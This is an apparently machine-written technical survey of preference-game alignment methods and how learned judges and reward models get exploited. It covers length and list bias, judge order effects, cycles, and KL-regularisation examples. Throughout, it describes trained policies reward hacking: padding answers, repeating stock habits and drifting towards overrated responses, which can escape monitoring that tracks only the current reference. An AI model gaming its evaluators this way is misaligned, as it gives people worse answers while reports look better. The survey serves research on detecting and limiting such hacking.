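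Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The models seem to have turned slight imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences.

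As with the false winner, even a slight but consistent preference for lists makes the unregularised equilibrium policy always add one. Lists then give neither player an advantage, because both write them. Length can keep increasing, because a longer answer can still win when both players already write long ones. This continues until the preference model stops favouring extra length or the answers reach the maximum the developers allow.

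Not every judge has a strong preference for length. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), five judges ranked five models' answers to 3,000 questions, and the longer answer won only 53.7% of the pairwise comparisons implied by the rankings. The answers also differed in quality, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of length as the rewritten pairs do.

Responses do get longer during training. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model from the same Skywork family that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. They then trained the policy with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. They call this self-play, although the payoff doesn't depend on an opponent. The table gives the changes on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on the easier prompts, averaged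 over three runs.

| Starting policy | Growth in length | Gain in raw win rate | Gain in length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 89% | 21.2 points | 11.4 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 27% | 13.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13% | 14.5 points | 11.0 points |

Tulu's answers nearly doubled in length, and its raw win rate rose far more than the other two policies'. After the adjustment for length, all three improved by about the same amount. Tulu started with the shortest answers, so people might have welcomed some of the extra text, but no human readers compared the answers. Preference games can also produce this drift. Nash-EMA, which trains a policy against an average of its past versions, moved towards longer, list-heavy answers.

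### What a length-controlled win rate corrects

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. AlpacaEval 2.0 fits a regression to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one of the predictors. In simplified form,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})} = a + b\,\ell,$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference in length, $b$ the judge's preference for length, and $a$ everything else that the judge likes about the model's answers. The length-controlled win rate is the prediction for $\ell = 0$. If a model wins 60% of its comparisons and length contributes 0.3 to the log-odds, its length-controlled win rate is about 53%.

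Controlling for length makes AlpacaEval's ranking of models agree better with people's. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 20 models with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous answers. The rank correlation was 81.4% without length control and 95.0% with it. However, the Arena ranking they used had also been adjusted to remove the effects of style, so some of the improvement may come from applying similar corrections to both rankings.

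Length control leaves all the judge's other preferences in place, including those for jargon and flattery. It can also remove too much, because its regression can't distinguish padding from extra information that people want. It changes only the evaluation, so a policy trained on a payoff that favours length still learns to write long answers. Answers with no content have also won automatic comparisons.

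### Habits that spread from answer to answer

Some errors are almost invisible in a single answer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to patients in counselling conversations. The payoff came from a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Two other LLM judges also scored the policy lower late in training than at its peak.

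By the end of training, about 60% of replies opened with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. MindEval scores fell most in the category for natural, unformulaic communication. In a parallel experiment with short stories, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Such habits also appeared in the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. The story prompts came from an online forum, and the share of reasoning texts that named it rose from 1% to 59%.

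A single reply that begins with "Okay" does no harm, so a test that compares single answers would probably miss this error. The payoff of a preference game also misses it, because it compares two answers to one prompt and doesn't penalize repetition across prompts. Showing the reward model more of the conversation didn't solve the problem. When Baldo and colleagues trained on exchanges of up to four replies and included the policy's earlier replies in the reward model's input, the benchmark score again rose and then fell.

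### The order of presentation

A model that reads two responses one after the other may favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes last. A policy cannot easily exploit this, because it controls its text but not its position. Suppose that position alone decides a share $s$ of the comparisons, whatever the responses say. These comparisons add a constant to the payoff, and the rest of the payoff shrinks by a factor of $1-s$. Apart from the constant, the policy then maximises

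$$(1-s)\,\hat P - \beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

which has the same solution as maximising $\hat P - \frac{\beta}{1-s}\,\mathrm{KL}$. A judge that follows position half the time therefore has the same effect as doubling the regularisation strength. The policy learns less from the comparisons, but position gives it no false lesson. This changes if some responses benefit more from a good position than others.

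Order effects also break antisymmetry. Developers can restore it by asking for both orders and averaging:

$$\tilde P(y \succ y') = \tfrac12\big[\hat P(y, y') + 1 - \hat P(y', y)\big],$$

where $\hat P(y, y')$ is the probability that the model prefers $y$ when $y$ comes first. This doubles the number of judgements, and it can't recover information from a judge that ignored the content.

Recent judges still show large order effects. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), 55.4% of pairs changed winner when the responses swapped places. Random inconsistency can't explain this, because a judge that picks its preferred response with probability $p$ each time gives different verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. One Gemma judge chose the first response about 88% of the time. A judge that did so regardless of content would change its winner in $0.88^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 79\%$ of pairs.

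Verdicts that depend on the order of the two answers contain little information about quality. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark with reference answers. The judges agreed with the reference on 60–69% of the pairs where order did not change the verdict and on 47–51% of the pairs where it did, which is about chance.

The size of the order effect differs greatly between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three judges compare summaries in both orders. Claude-Haiku-4.5's verdict depended on order in 908 cases. It favoured the second response in 794 of these and the first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases and little overall preference for either position. Of the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), only GPT-5.4 showed no clear order effect on overall preference in either condition.

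The direction of a judge's order effect can change from one task to another. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second response in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first on 21 of 29 questions. That sample is small, but it suggests that developers can't measure a judge's order effect on one task and subtract it on all others. The judges in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* showed only a small effect, with each of the five positions winning between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, where 20% would be neutral.

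Grading one response at a time avoids this problem, but the scores can still depend on the order of items in the grading rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied that order and found that the top-ranked response changed on 15–41% of prompts. On those prompts, a training method that keeps the highest-scoring response would reinforce a different answer depending on the order.

### Cycles in the verdicts of LLM judges

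Xu and colleagues measured how often an LLM judge's verdicts are intransitive, meaning that they form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), when three models answer the same AlpacaEval instruction. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0–8.5% of instructions produced a cycle, depending on which models it compared. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the range was 20.9–22.9%. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Both judges are several generations old, so these rates may not apply to current judges.

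Order effects cause many of these cycles. For more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict depended on the order of the two responses in at least one comparison. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced 17–44% fewer intransitive cases than assigning positions at random, but some remained even where order made no difference. GPT-3.5-Turbo had slightly more intransitive cases after averaging, because many of its averages were close to 50%, where a small error can reverse the verdict. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its dependence on order but made cycles more common.

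GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were most often intransitive when the three models it was comparing were about equally good. Self-play constantly creates this situation because it compares several responses from the same policy. A false cycle among responses this close in quality does people little harm, but it can still keep training from settling on one answer.

Xu and colleagues found cycles among single answers but none in the overall win rates between the 20 models, which showed only smaller inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude-3-Opus. If the preferences fit a consistent set of scores, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude-3-Opus, but it won 72%. Such gaps were enough to change rankings, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever model served as the fixed opponent. A policy's win rate against one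 opponent can therefore be a poor guide to its rank among many.

### Confident verdicts between near-identical responses

If two responses mean the same thing, a good preference model should give each about a 50% chance of winning. *S-SPPO* argues that PairRM often fails to do this and that its overconfidence makes self-play degenerate. As evidence, it compares PairRM's margins with a separate model's scores for how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are. Even when the similarity exceeded 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical, PairRM could give win rates close to 0 or 1.

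With SPPO's step size of $\eta = 1000$, a response that wins 90% of the time has a target log-probability change of $1000 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 400$, while a near-copy that wins 10% of the time has a target of −400. The policy has to make one far more likely than the other, although they say almost the same thing. According to *S-SPPO*, such pairs come to dominate the training signal, and the policy fits PairRM's noise instead of real differences in quality.

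The method makes two corrections. The first, semantic gating, moves the win rate towards one half when the responses are similar:

$$\hat P_c = \tfrac12 + (1 - S)\big(\hat P - \tfrac12\big),$$

where $S$ is the similarity of the winning and losing responses according to a small text encoder. With $S = 0.95$, the targets of 400 and −400 shrink to 20 and −20. Because $S$ doesn't depend on which response comes first, the corrected preference is still antisymmetric. *S-SPPO* proves that the corrected game keeps SPPO's convergence guarantee.

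Gating shrinks estimates towards one half but never changes which response is preferred. Like any other shrinking of this kind, it can slow the approach to a false winner but not prevent it. The practical version of the method applies the same factor $1-S$ to both responses to a prompt, so it in effect takes a smaller training step on prompts whose best and worst responses are alike.

The second correction compensates for a side effect of the first. When many targets are close to one half, training does little to keep the policy's representations of different responses apart, and *S-SPPO* warns that they could collapse into one. It adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for similarity between the policy's final internal states for the two responses. The paper proves that this penalty moves the equilibrium by at most $2\lambda M$ in win rate, where $M$ bounds the penalty term. This bound is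 uninformative at the setting used, $\lambda = 1$. Since $M$ can be as large as 1, the bound can be as large as 2, but no opponent's win rate can exceed one half by more than one half.

After three rounds, Llama-3-8B trained with S-SPPO reached a win rate of 52.19% and a length-controlled win rate of 47.46% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Plain SPPO reached 46.84% and 44.79%. S-SPPO's answers were longer, averaging 2,287 characters against SPPO's 2,128, and length control cut its lead from 5.4 points to 2.7. With the benchmark's other judge setting, labelled GPT-4, S-SPPO scored 46.52% and 40.95%. For Mistral-7B, the length-controlled lead over SPPO was 1.2 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

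The main ablation removed each correction in turn. These are the length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B.

| Training method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 35.69% | 42.24% | 44.79% |
| With gating only | 38.39% | 43.91% | 46.16% |
| With separated representations only | 37.01% | 43.79% | 45.20% |
| With both | 38.18% | 44.77% | 47.46% |

Each correction helps, and the two together help most. But the differences in the last round are small for a benchmark with 805 prompts, where a raw win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The result depends little on the encoder, as two larger encoders gave 46.9% and 47.7%.

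The ablation is stronger evidence that the method works than that the diagnosis is correct. Plain SPPO improves in every round of the table. It declines over rounds only with Llama-3 on two other benchmarks, for which the paper reports no ablation. No ablation shrinks all targets equally, whether or not the responses are similar, so the benefit of gating could come from smaller training steps in general.

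Reward models can respond to meaning even when the wording changes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that they still preferred better answers to worse ones after a model paraphrased the answers. This is consistent with *S-SPPO*, since a reward model can prefer a clearly better answer in any wording and still be overconfident when comparing two versions of the same answer. The encoder can make the opposite mistake. *S-SPPO* acknowledges that a single negation can reverse the meaning of a mathematical answer while the encoder still rates the two versions as similar, and gating then weakens a correct preference.

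## Are pairwise preference models easier to exploit than reward scores?

Unlike reward models, pairwise preference models can represent cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Researchers disagree about whether this makes them harder or easier to exploit. They may be harder to exploit because they can fit people's choices more closely, or easier because they have more to learn from the same number of labels.

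In their review of earlier work, Munos and colleagues mention "the potential to avoid reward hacking" as an advantage of optimising preferences directly. They give no argument for this, and their summarisation experiment can't test it. They say the game-trained policies were hard to compare fairly with the RLHF baseline because the two relied on different learned models, whose quality also matters. The better arguments for pairwise models are theoretical and concern cycles and average utility.

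### Preferences that no score can represent

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, when no pair is tied, scores can order every pair as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The result applies beyond the Bradley-Terry model because the scores only have to match the majority's order, not the preference probabilities.

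The paper then estimates how common cycles are, assuming that at least three labellers rank all $n$ responses independently and that every ranking is equally likely. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. With three labellers and three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) form a cycle. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so with three labellers an average of 6.7 triples are cyclic.

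The result depends largely on its assumption about rankings. If all rankings are equally likely, no response is better than any other, and in a large population the true preference is 50% for every pair. A reward model that gives every response the same score represents this perfectly. The cycles exist only in the majorities of a small panel, and a preference model that reproduced them would be fitting sampling noise. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as holding under a "Luce-type" model, a family that normally allows some responses to be better than others, but the proof published in March 2025 covers only equally likely rankings.

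The theorem also assumes that the panel's preferences are known exactly. It shows that a reward model can't express some of these preferences, but not that a pairwise model would learn them.

Cycles occur in practice. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that observed intransitive preferences in human data. But a cycle among poor responses does no harm if there is a Condorcet winner.

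Reward scores can also misrepresent preferences that contain no cycle. In an example from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility*, two labellers rank three responses $y_1, y_2, y_3$ from best to worst, and three labellers rank them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. The Condorcet winner is $y_3$, because 60% of labellers prefer it to each alternative. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair gives $y_1$ the highest score and predicts that it beats $y_3$ 58% of the time. That is 18 percentage points too high, and more data would not remove the error. It is debatable whether $y_1$ is the wrong answer, though, since every labeller ranks it first or second and two of the five rank $y_3$ last.

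### Average utility when the preferences are known

A response that wins more comparisons isn't always the one that benefits people most, because a vote doesn't record how strongly someone feels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that each person chooses by a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

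$$P(\text{person } i \text{ chooses } y \text{ over } y') = \sigma\big(\kappa\,(u_i(y) - u_i(y'))\big).$$

The larger $\kappa$ is, the more reliably people choose the response with the higher utility. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the worst-case population. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the achievable utility.

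With unlimited comparisons, the equilibrium policy has a distortion of at most

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is about 2.5 for $\kappa = 5$ and 5 for $\kappa = 10$. No method can guarantee a better ratio for large sets of responses if each person supplies one comparison. RLHF does worse. Without a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, its distortion is at most $D(\kappa)^2$ and at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially in $\kappa$.

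The proof for the equilibrium policy is short. Let $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ be the policy with the highest average utility $U$ within the KL limit. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including $\pi_{\text{opt}}$. Gölz and colleagues bound the S-shaped curve $\sigma$ by straight lines, which turns a statement about win rates into one about average utilities:

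$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi^{\ast} \succ \pi_{\text{opt}}) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \kappa\big(L\,U(\pi^{\ast}) - \ell\,U(\pi_{\text{opt}})\big), \qquad L = \tfrac14,\quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa) - \frac12}{\kappa}.$$

Rearranging gives $U(\pi_{\text{opt}})/U(\pi^{\ast}) \le L/\ell$, and $L/\ell$ equals $D(\kappa)$.

RLHF's exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses in the data and the responses that the policy can give. This example fits the construction in the proof, with $\kappa = 5$. For 97% of people, response $a$ has utility 0.2, $b$ has 0 and $c$ has 1. For the other 3%, $b$ has utility 1 and the others have 0. People choose $a$ over $b$ 71% of the time. But if $c$ appears in the data a thousand times as often as $a$ or $b$, the scores of $a$ and $b$ depend almost entirely on how often each beats $c$. Because of the 3%, $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does (3.6% against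 3.2%), so the fitted scores predict that $b$ beats $a$ 53% of the time.

If the reference policy gives $a$ and $b$ half the time each and almost never gives $c$, training on the scores moves the policy towards $b$, even though $b$'s average utility is 0.03 and $a$'s is 0.19. A policy that always answers $b$ has a learned win rate of 51% against this reference policy, but a true win rate of 40%. This is preference hacking of a reward model, and it happens even with unlimited data. A pairwise model trained on the same data would learn that people prefer $a$ to $b$.

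Actual losses may be much smaller than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees. The equilibrium policy's distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.28. A variant that gives different groups different answers reduced it to 1.08.

All of this assumes that the pairwise preferences are accurate. If the learned preference is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the equilibrium policy is only sure to win $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ of its comparisons with $\pi_{\text{opt}}$, and the same steps give

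$$U(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{U(\pi_{\text{opt}})}{D(\kappa)} - \frac{4\varepsilon}{\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 5$ and a best achievable utility of 0.8, the guarantee is 0.32 for a perfect preference model and 0.24 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and there is no useful guarantee at $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

Gölz and colleagues give a version of their guarantee for finite data. Its error term grows as the rarest response becomes rarer in the data. If that response appears half as often, keeping the error term the same size takes about four times as many comparisons. A response that never appears in the data has no guarantee. Their finite-data bound for RLHF without a KL limit contains the same factor, so the comparison doesn't favour reward models on this point. The analysis also treats one prompt at a time, so it leaves out how a model generalises between prompts, which is where a neural network's errors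 on new text would arise.

### The cost of learning each pair separately

The opposing argument starts with estimation error. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, compare two ways of estimating the same preferences from the same labels. There are $K$ responses to a prompt and $M = K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and $n$ people label each pair. The true preferences follow from scores, in a linear form that is simpler than Bradley-Terry:

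$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \tfrac12 + r_i - r_j,$$

where the scores sum to zero and none exceeds 1/4 in size.

The pairwise estimator uses the share of the $n$ labels that favour $y_i$ over $y_j$, and ignores all other pairs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that one such share is off by $\alpha$ or more to $2e^{-2n\alpha^2}$. Adding this up over all $M$ pairs and setting the total equal to $\delta$ gives a bound on the worst error that holds with probability $1-\delta$:

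$$\varepsilon_{\text{pair}} \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The reward estimator gives each response its average margin over the others,

$$\hat r_i = \frac1K \sum_{j \ne i}\big(\text{share preferring } y_i \text{ to } y_j - \tfrac12\big),$$

and predicts each preference from the difference between two scores. Each score pools the labels from $K-1$ comparisons, so it rests on $n(K-1)$ labels instead of $n$. A predicted preference is off by at most the sum of the errors in its two scores, so it is enough to keep each of them below $\alpha/2$. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the $K$ scores gives

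$$\varepsilon_{\text{score}} \le \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}}.$$

The score bound is smaller than the pairwise bound by a factor of order $\sqrt K$. With $K = 100$, $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.05$, there are 4,950 pairs and 247,500 labels. The pairwise bound is 0.35 and the score bound is 0.06, a ratio of about 6, which is less than $\sqrt{100} = 10$ because of the constants in the bounds. By the guarantee for equilibrium policies, the policy trained on pairwise estimates is guaranteed to win at least 15% of the time against its worst opponent, compared with 44% for the policy trained on scores. Lowering the pairwise bound to match the score bound would take about 1,860 labels per pair, or 9.2 million in total.

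### How far the argument holds

Formenti and colleagues compare upper bounds, and a larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger error. In this case, though, the pairwise error is larger. If all the true preferences are close to 50%, a normal approximation puts the typical worst error at about 0.27 for the pairwise estimates and 0.035 for the scores, a ratio of nearly 8.

The assumption that scores exist matters more. When no scores can reproduce the true preferences, the reward estimator has a second source of error, the misfit between those preferences and the closest fit that scores can give. More labels reduce the sampling error but not the misfit. The table gives the bounds for $K = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and its last column allows for a misfit of up to 0.05 on some pair.

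| Labels per pair | Pairwise estimator | Reward estimator, no misfit | Reward estimator, misfit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.349 | 0.057 | 0.107 |
| 500 | 0.110 | 0.018 | 0.068 |
| 5,000 | 0.035 | 0.006 | 0.056 |

The pairwise bound falls below the score bound at about 1,700 labels per pair if the misfit is 0.05, and at about 150 if it is 0.17, as in the three-response cycle of Munos and colleagues. Developers rarely have even 150 labels on a single pair, so an estimator that learned each pair separately would do worse than scores in most realistic cases.

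The factor of $\sqrt K$ also depends on having many responses to the same prompt, with labels on every pair. UltraFeedback, the dataset Tsai and colleagues used, has four responses per prompt, and with $K = 4$ the pairwise bound is only 1.2 times the score bound.

A neural preference model uses the same weights for every comparison, so a label on one pair changes its predictions for others. If it learns that people like correct answers, it applies this to unlabelled pairs too, much as a reward model does. The $\sqrt K$ factor assumes a separate estimate for each pair, which no one uses to train a language model, so it describes an extreme case. The disadvantage of a real pairwise model could be far smaller. It could also be larger, if the network uses its extra freedom to learn spurious patterns that depend on both responses at once. The bounds can't settle this because they don't model a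 neural network.

Finally, solving a preference game doesn't require an accurate estimate for every pair. Brodkey and colleagues prove this for a method that asks a new person at each step to compare a response from the current policy with one drawn at random from the rest. With $K$ responses, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with $K-1$ instead of $K(K-1)/2$. For 100 responses, that factor is 99 instead of 4,950. The proof doesn't rely on scores existing, so most of the extra labelling a pairwise model seems to need is for pairs that the policy will never have to choose between. But the method needs fresh human answers throughout training, so a developer who fits a preference model once and then trains against it doesn't get this reduction.

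### What training runs show

Experiments comparing the two kinds of payoff disagree. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 study of training with AI feedback, includes a test that favours single-response judgements. An LLM judge compared two solutions to a problem, and the one it picked earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The policy hacked this payoff faster than a baseline in which the judge saw one solution at a time, with the number of judgements matched. Training moved the policy towards the judge's preferences more efficiently, but those preferences depended on things other than correctness. The run was preliminary. The judge was also a prompted language model, so the result doesn't bear on how many labels a learned preference model needs.

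*ReinDriveGen* (2026), which trains a video generator on unusual driving scenes, found scores easier to exploit than pairwise preferences. Its pairwise model predicted preferences on test data more accurately than a model that scored each video alone. When the score replaced the pairwise payoff in five scenarios, with 200 training steps each, the videos improved little and sometimes showed artefacts of reward hacking. The evidence for the artefacts is a set of example videos. The paper attributes the problem to tiny differences in score that training amplified into misleading updates. That is a fault in how training used the scores, and *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reduced hacking in image generation by keeping the reward model but converting its scores into win rates.

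Greater accuracy on test data doesn't mean that pairwise models are harder to exploit. *RRM* (2024) attributes their better results to their flexibility and larger function class, but this same property is a weakness according to the $\sqrt K$ argument. A flexible model can do better on comparisons that resemble its training data and worse on responses that the data doesn't cover but policy training finds.

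Some methods that seek the equilibrium of a preference game don't use a pairwise model. Tsai and colleagues studied the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, in which a language model rates each response against a rubric and the ratings replace win rates. These ratings can't represent cyclic preferences, so the method loses the expressiveness that motivated the game. They point out that the theoretical guarantees don't apply to the practical version.

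### The experiment that would decide it

A pairwise model has less misfit than a reward score but more estimation error. It should be a safer payoff when people's preferences are far from any ranking and labels are plentiful, and a riskier one when scores fit well and labels are scarce. Current preference data look closer to the second case because they contain few labels per pair and preference cycles appear to be uncommon. However, no one has measured how much of the pairwise model's disadvantage remains when a neural network shares information between pairs.

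To compare how exploitable the two kinds of model are, developers could fit both to the same human comparisons, starting from the same network. They would convert the scores into win rates so that both payoffs have the same form, then train policies against each with the same algorithm, opponent and KL penalty. People would compare these policies with the reference policy at several points in training, at equal KL divergence. Repeating this with different amounts of data would test the main prediction of the $\sqrt K$ argument, that the gap between learned and true win rates starts out wider for the pairwise model and narrows as labels accumulate. A simulated population with a known share of preference cycles could show at what point the advantage shifts from one kind of model to the other.

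## Keeping the policy close to a reference policy

Any payoff learned from scores or pairwise comparisons overrates some responses. The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The less often the reference policy gives a response, the more the penalty discourages it, so it protects best against overrated responses that the reference policy very rarely gives.

### A rare response that the model overrates

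Suppose the reference policy gives a good response to a prompt 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. The preference model predicts that the bad response beats the good one with probability 0.9, but only 10% of people prefer it. (Each response can stand for a whole class of similar texts, since a language model gives any single long text a tiny probability.) Whatever mixture the opponent plays, the bad response has a learned payoff 0.4 higher than the good one. At equilibrium the odds of the bad response are therefore

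$$\frac{\pi^{\ast}(\text{bad})}{\pi^{\ast}(\text{good})} = \frac{1}{99}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{0.4}{\beta}\right).$$

| β | Share of bad responses | Learned win rate over the reference | True win rate over the reference | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 50.2% | 49.8% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 7% | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 36% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 97% | 88.3% | 11.7% | 4.3 |

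As $\beta$ falls, the learned win rate rises and the true win rate falls by the same amount. A developer who chose $\beta$ by the learned win rate would pick the smallest value in the table, which is the worst for people.

The bad response's probability rises abruptly, with most of the increase occurring as $\beta$ falls from 0.2 to 0.05. It reaches one half at $\beta \approx 0.087$. Making the bad response rarer under the reference policy helps only modestly, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If the reference policy gave the bad response 10,000 times less often, or once in a million responses, its probability would still reach one half at $\beta \approx 0.029$.

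### How Nash-MD and SPPO limit drift

Nash-MD uses its mixture of the current and reference policies as both the starting point of each update and the opponent. Let $\ell_t$ be the logarithm of the bad response's odds after $t$ rounds, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ its value under the reference policy. In the example, one round of Nash-MD gives

$$\ell_{t+1} = (1-\eta\beta)\,\ell_t + \eta\beta\,\ell_{\text{ref}} + 0.4\,\eta.$$

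Each update, the payoff adds $0.4\eta$ and the mixture removes a fraction $\eta\beta$ of the distance from $\ell_{\text{ref}}$. These effects balance at $\ell_{\text{ref}} + 0.4/\beta$, the equilibrium in the table. The restraint comes entirely from the starting point, and changing the opponent makes no difference here because the bad response has the same lead against every opponent.

The version for language models separates these two uses. Munos and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.005 to 0.02 and used $\beta = 0.008$ for all their preference-game policies, so the mixture weight changed only the opponent. At that strength, a payoff lead of 0.4 offsets a KL divergence of 50, and the equilibrium policy would give the bad response almost every time even if the reference policy gave it once in a billion. Training ran for 10,000 steps and may have stopped well short of the equilibrium.

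Their results still suggest that the choice of opponent affects how far a policy's gains depend on the training model. Policies trained against heavier mixtures lost to the self-play policy less often under PaLM 2 Large than under the preference model used in training. With a mixture weight of 0.625, the win rate was 24% under the training model (with the KL penalty included) and 45% under PaLM 2. With a weight of 0.75, the figures were 19% and 31%. Part of self-play's lead may therefore have come from exploiting the training model. PaLM 2's preferences between similar summaries may also just be weaker, which would move all these win rates towards 50%. Self-play still beat both policies under PaLM 2, so a heavier mixture was not better overall.

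A fixed reference limits drift and also helps the algorithm converge. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as a magnet that stops the policy from cycling around the equilibrium. The same paper reviews a 2025 method with a two-step update, in which the policy's distance from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\beta$ per round, for step sizes up to $1/(\beta+3)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the largest permitted step, about 70 rounds reduce the bound on the distance tenfold. But if the payoff is flawed, faster convergence only means that the policy reaches the 36% share of bad responses in the table sooner.

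SPPO has no fixed reference, so after $T$ exact rounds the odds in the example are $\frac{1}{99}\exp(0.4\,\eta T)$, the same as at the regularised equilibrium with $\beta = 1/(\eta T)$. Stopping early therefore works like a penalty that weakens with every round. With SPPO's step size of 1000, even one exact round would correspond to $\beta = 0.001$. Real fine-tuning doesn't get near such targets, so the drift depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Li and colleagues point out that INPO, another self-play method from 2024, does keep a KL penalty towards a fixed reference.

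### References that move during training

Some methods penalise distance from a reference policy but update the reference during training. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the previous round's policy as the reference for each update. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) approaches the equilibrium of a regularised game and, according to a later paper by Tang, Yoon and colleagues, periodically resets the reference to the current policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* describes a method that replaces Nash-MD's mixture with an anchor that slowly follows the policy.

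A fixed reference keeps the policy away from the equilibrium of the original game, which makes the policy worse if the payoff is accurate. Resetting the reference lets the policy continue towards that equilibrium while keeping each stage stable.

Resetting the reference gives up most of the protection if the payoff is wrong. In the two-response example with $\beta = 0.2$, if each stage trains to equilibrium and the resulting policy becomes the next reference, each stage multiplies the odds of the bad response by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. The bad response's share rises from 1% to 7%, 36%, 80% and 97% over four stages, ending where training with a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.05$ would. No stage moves the policy further than a KL divergence of 0.43 from its current reference, but the final policy is 4.3 from the original one. A developer who monitored only the distance from the current reference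 would miss how far the policy had moved overall.

A moving reference still limits how fast the policy changes. This helps only if people evaluate the policy between resets and can stop the process.

### Three measures of distance

The KL divergence in the preference game averages over the trained policy's responses. Researchers often call it the reverse KL to distinguish it from the forward KL, which averages over the reference policy's responses. A third option, the chi-squared divergence, squares the relative change in each response's probability. The table applies each divergence, multiplied by $\beta$, to the example.

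| Penalty | Definition | Bad responses at β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$ | 1.5% | 7% | 36% | 97% |
| Forward KL | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)]$ | 1.6% | 51% | 75% | 88% |
| Chi-squared | $\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)^2]$ | 1.4% | 3% | 5% | 9% |

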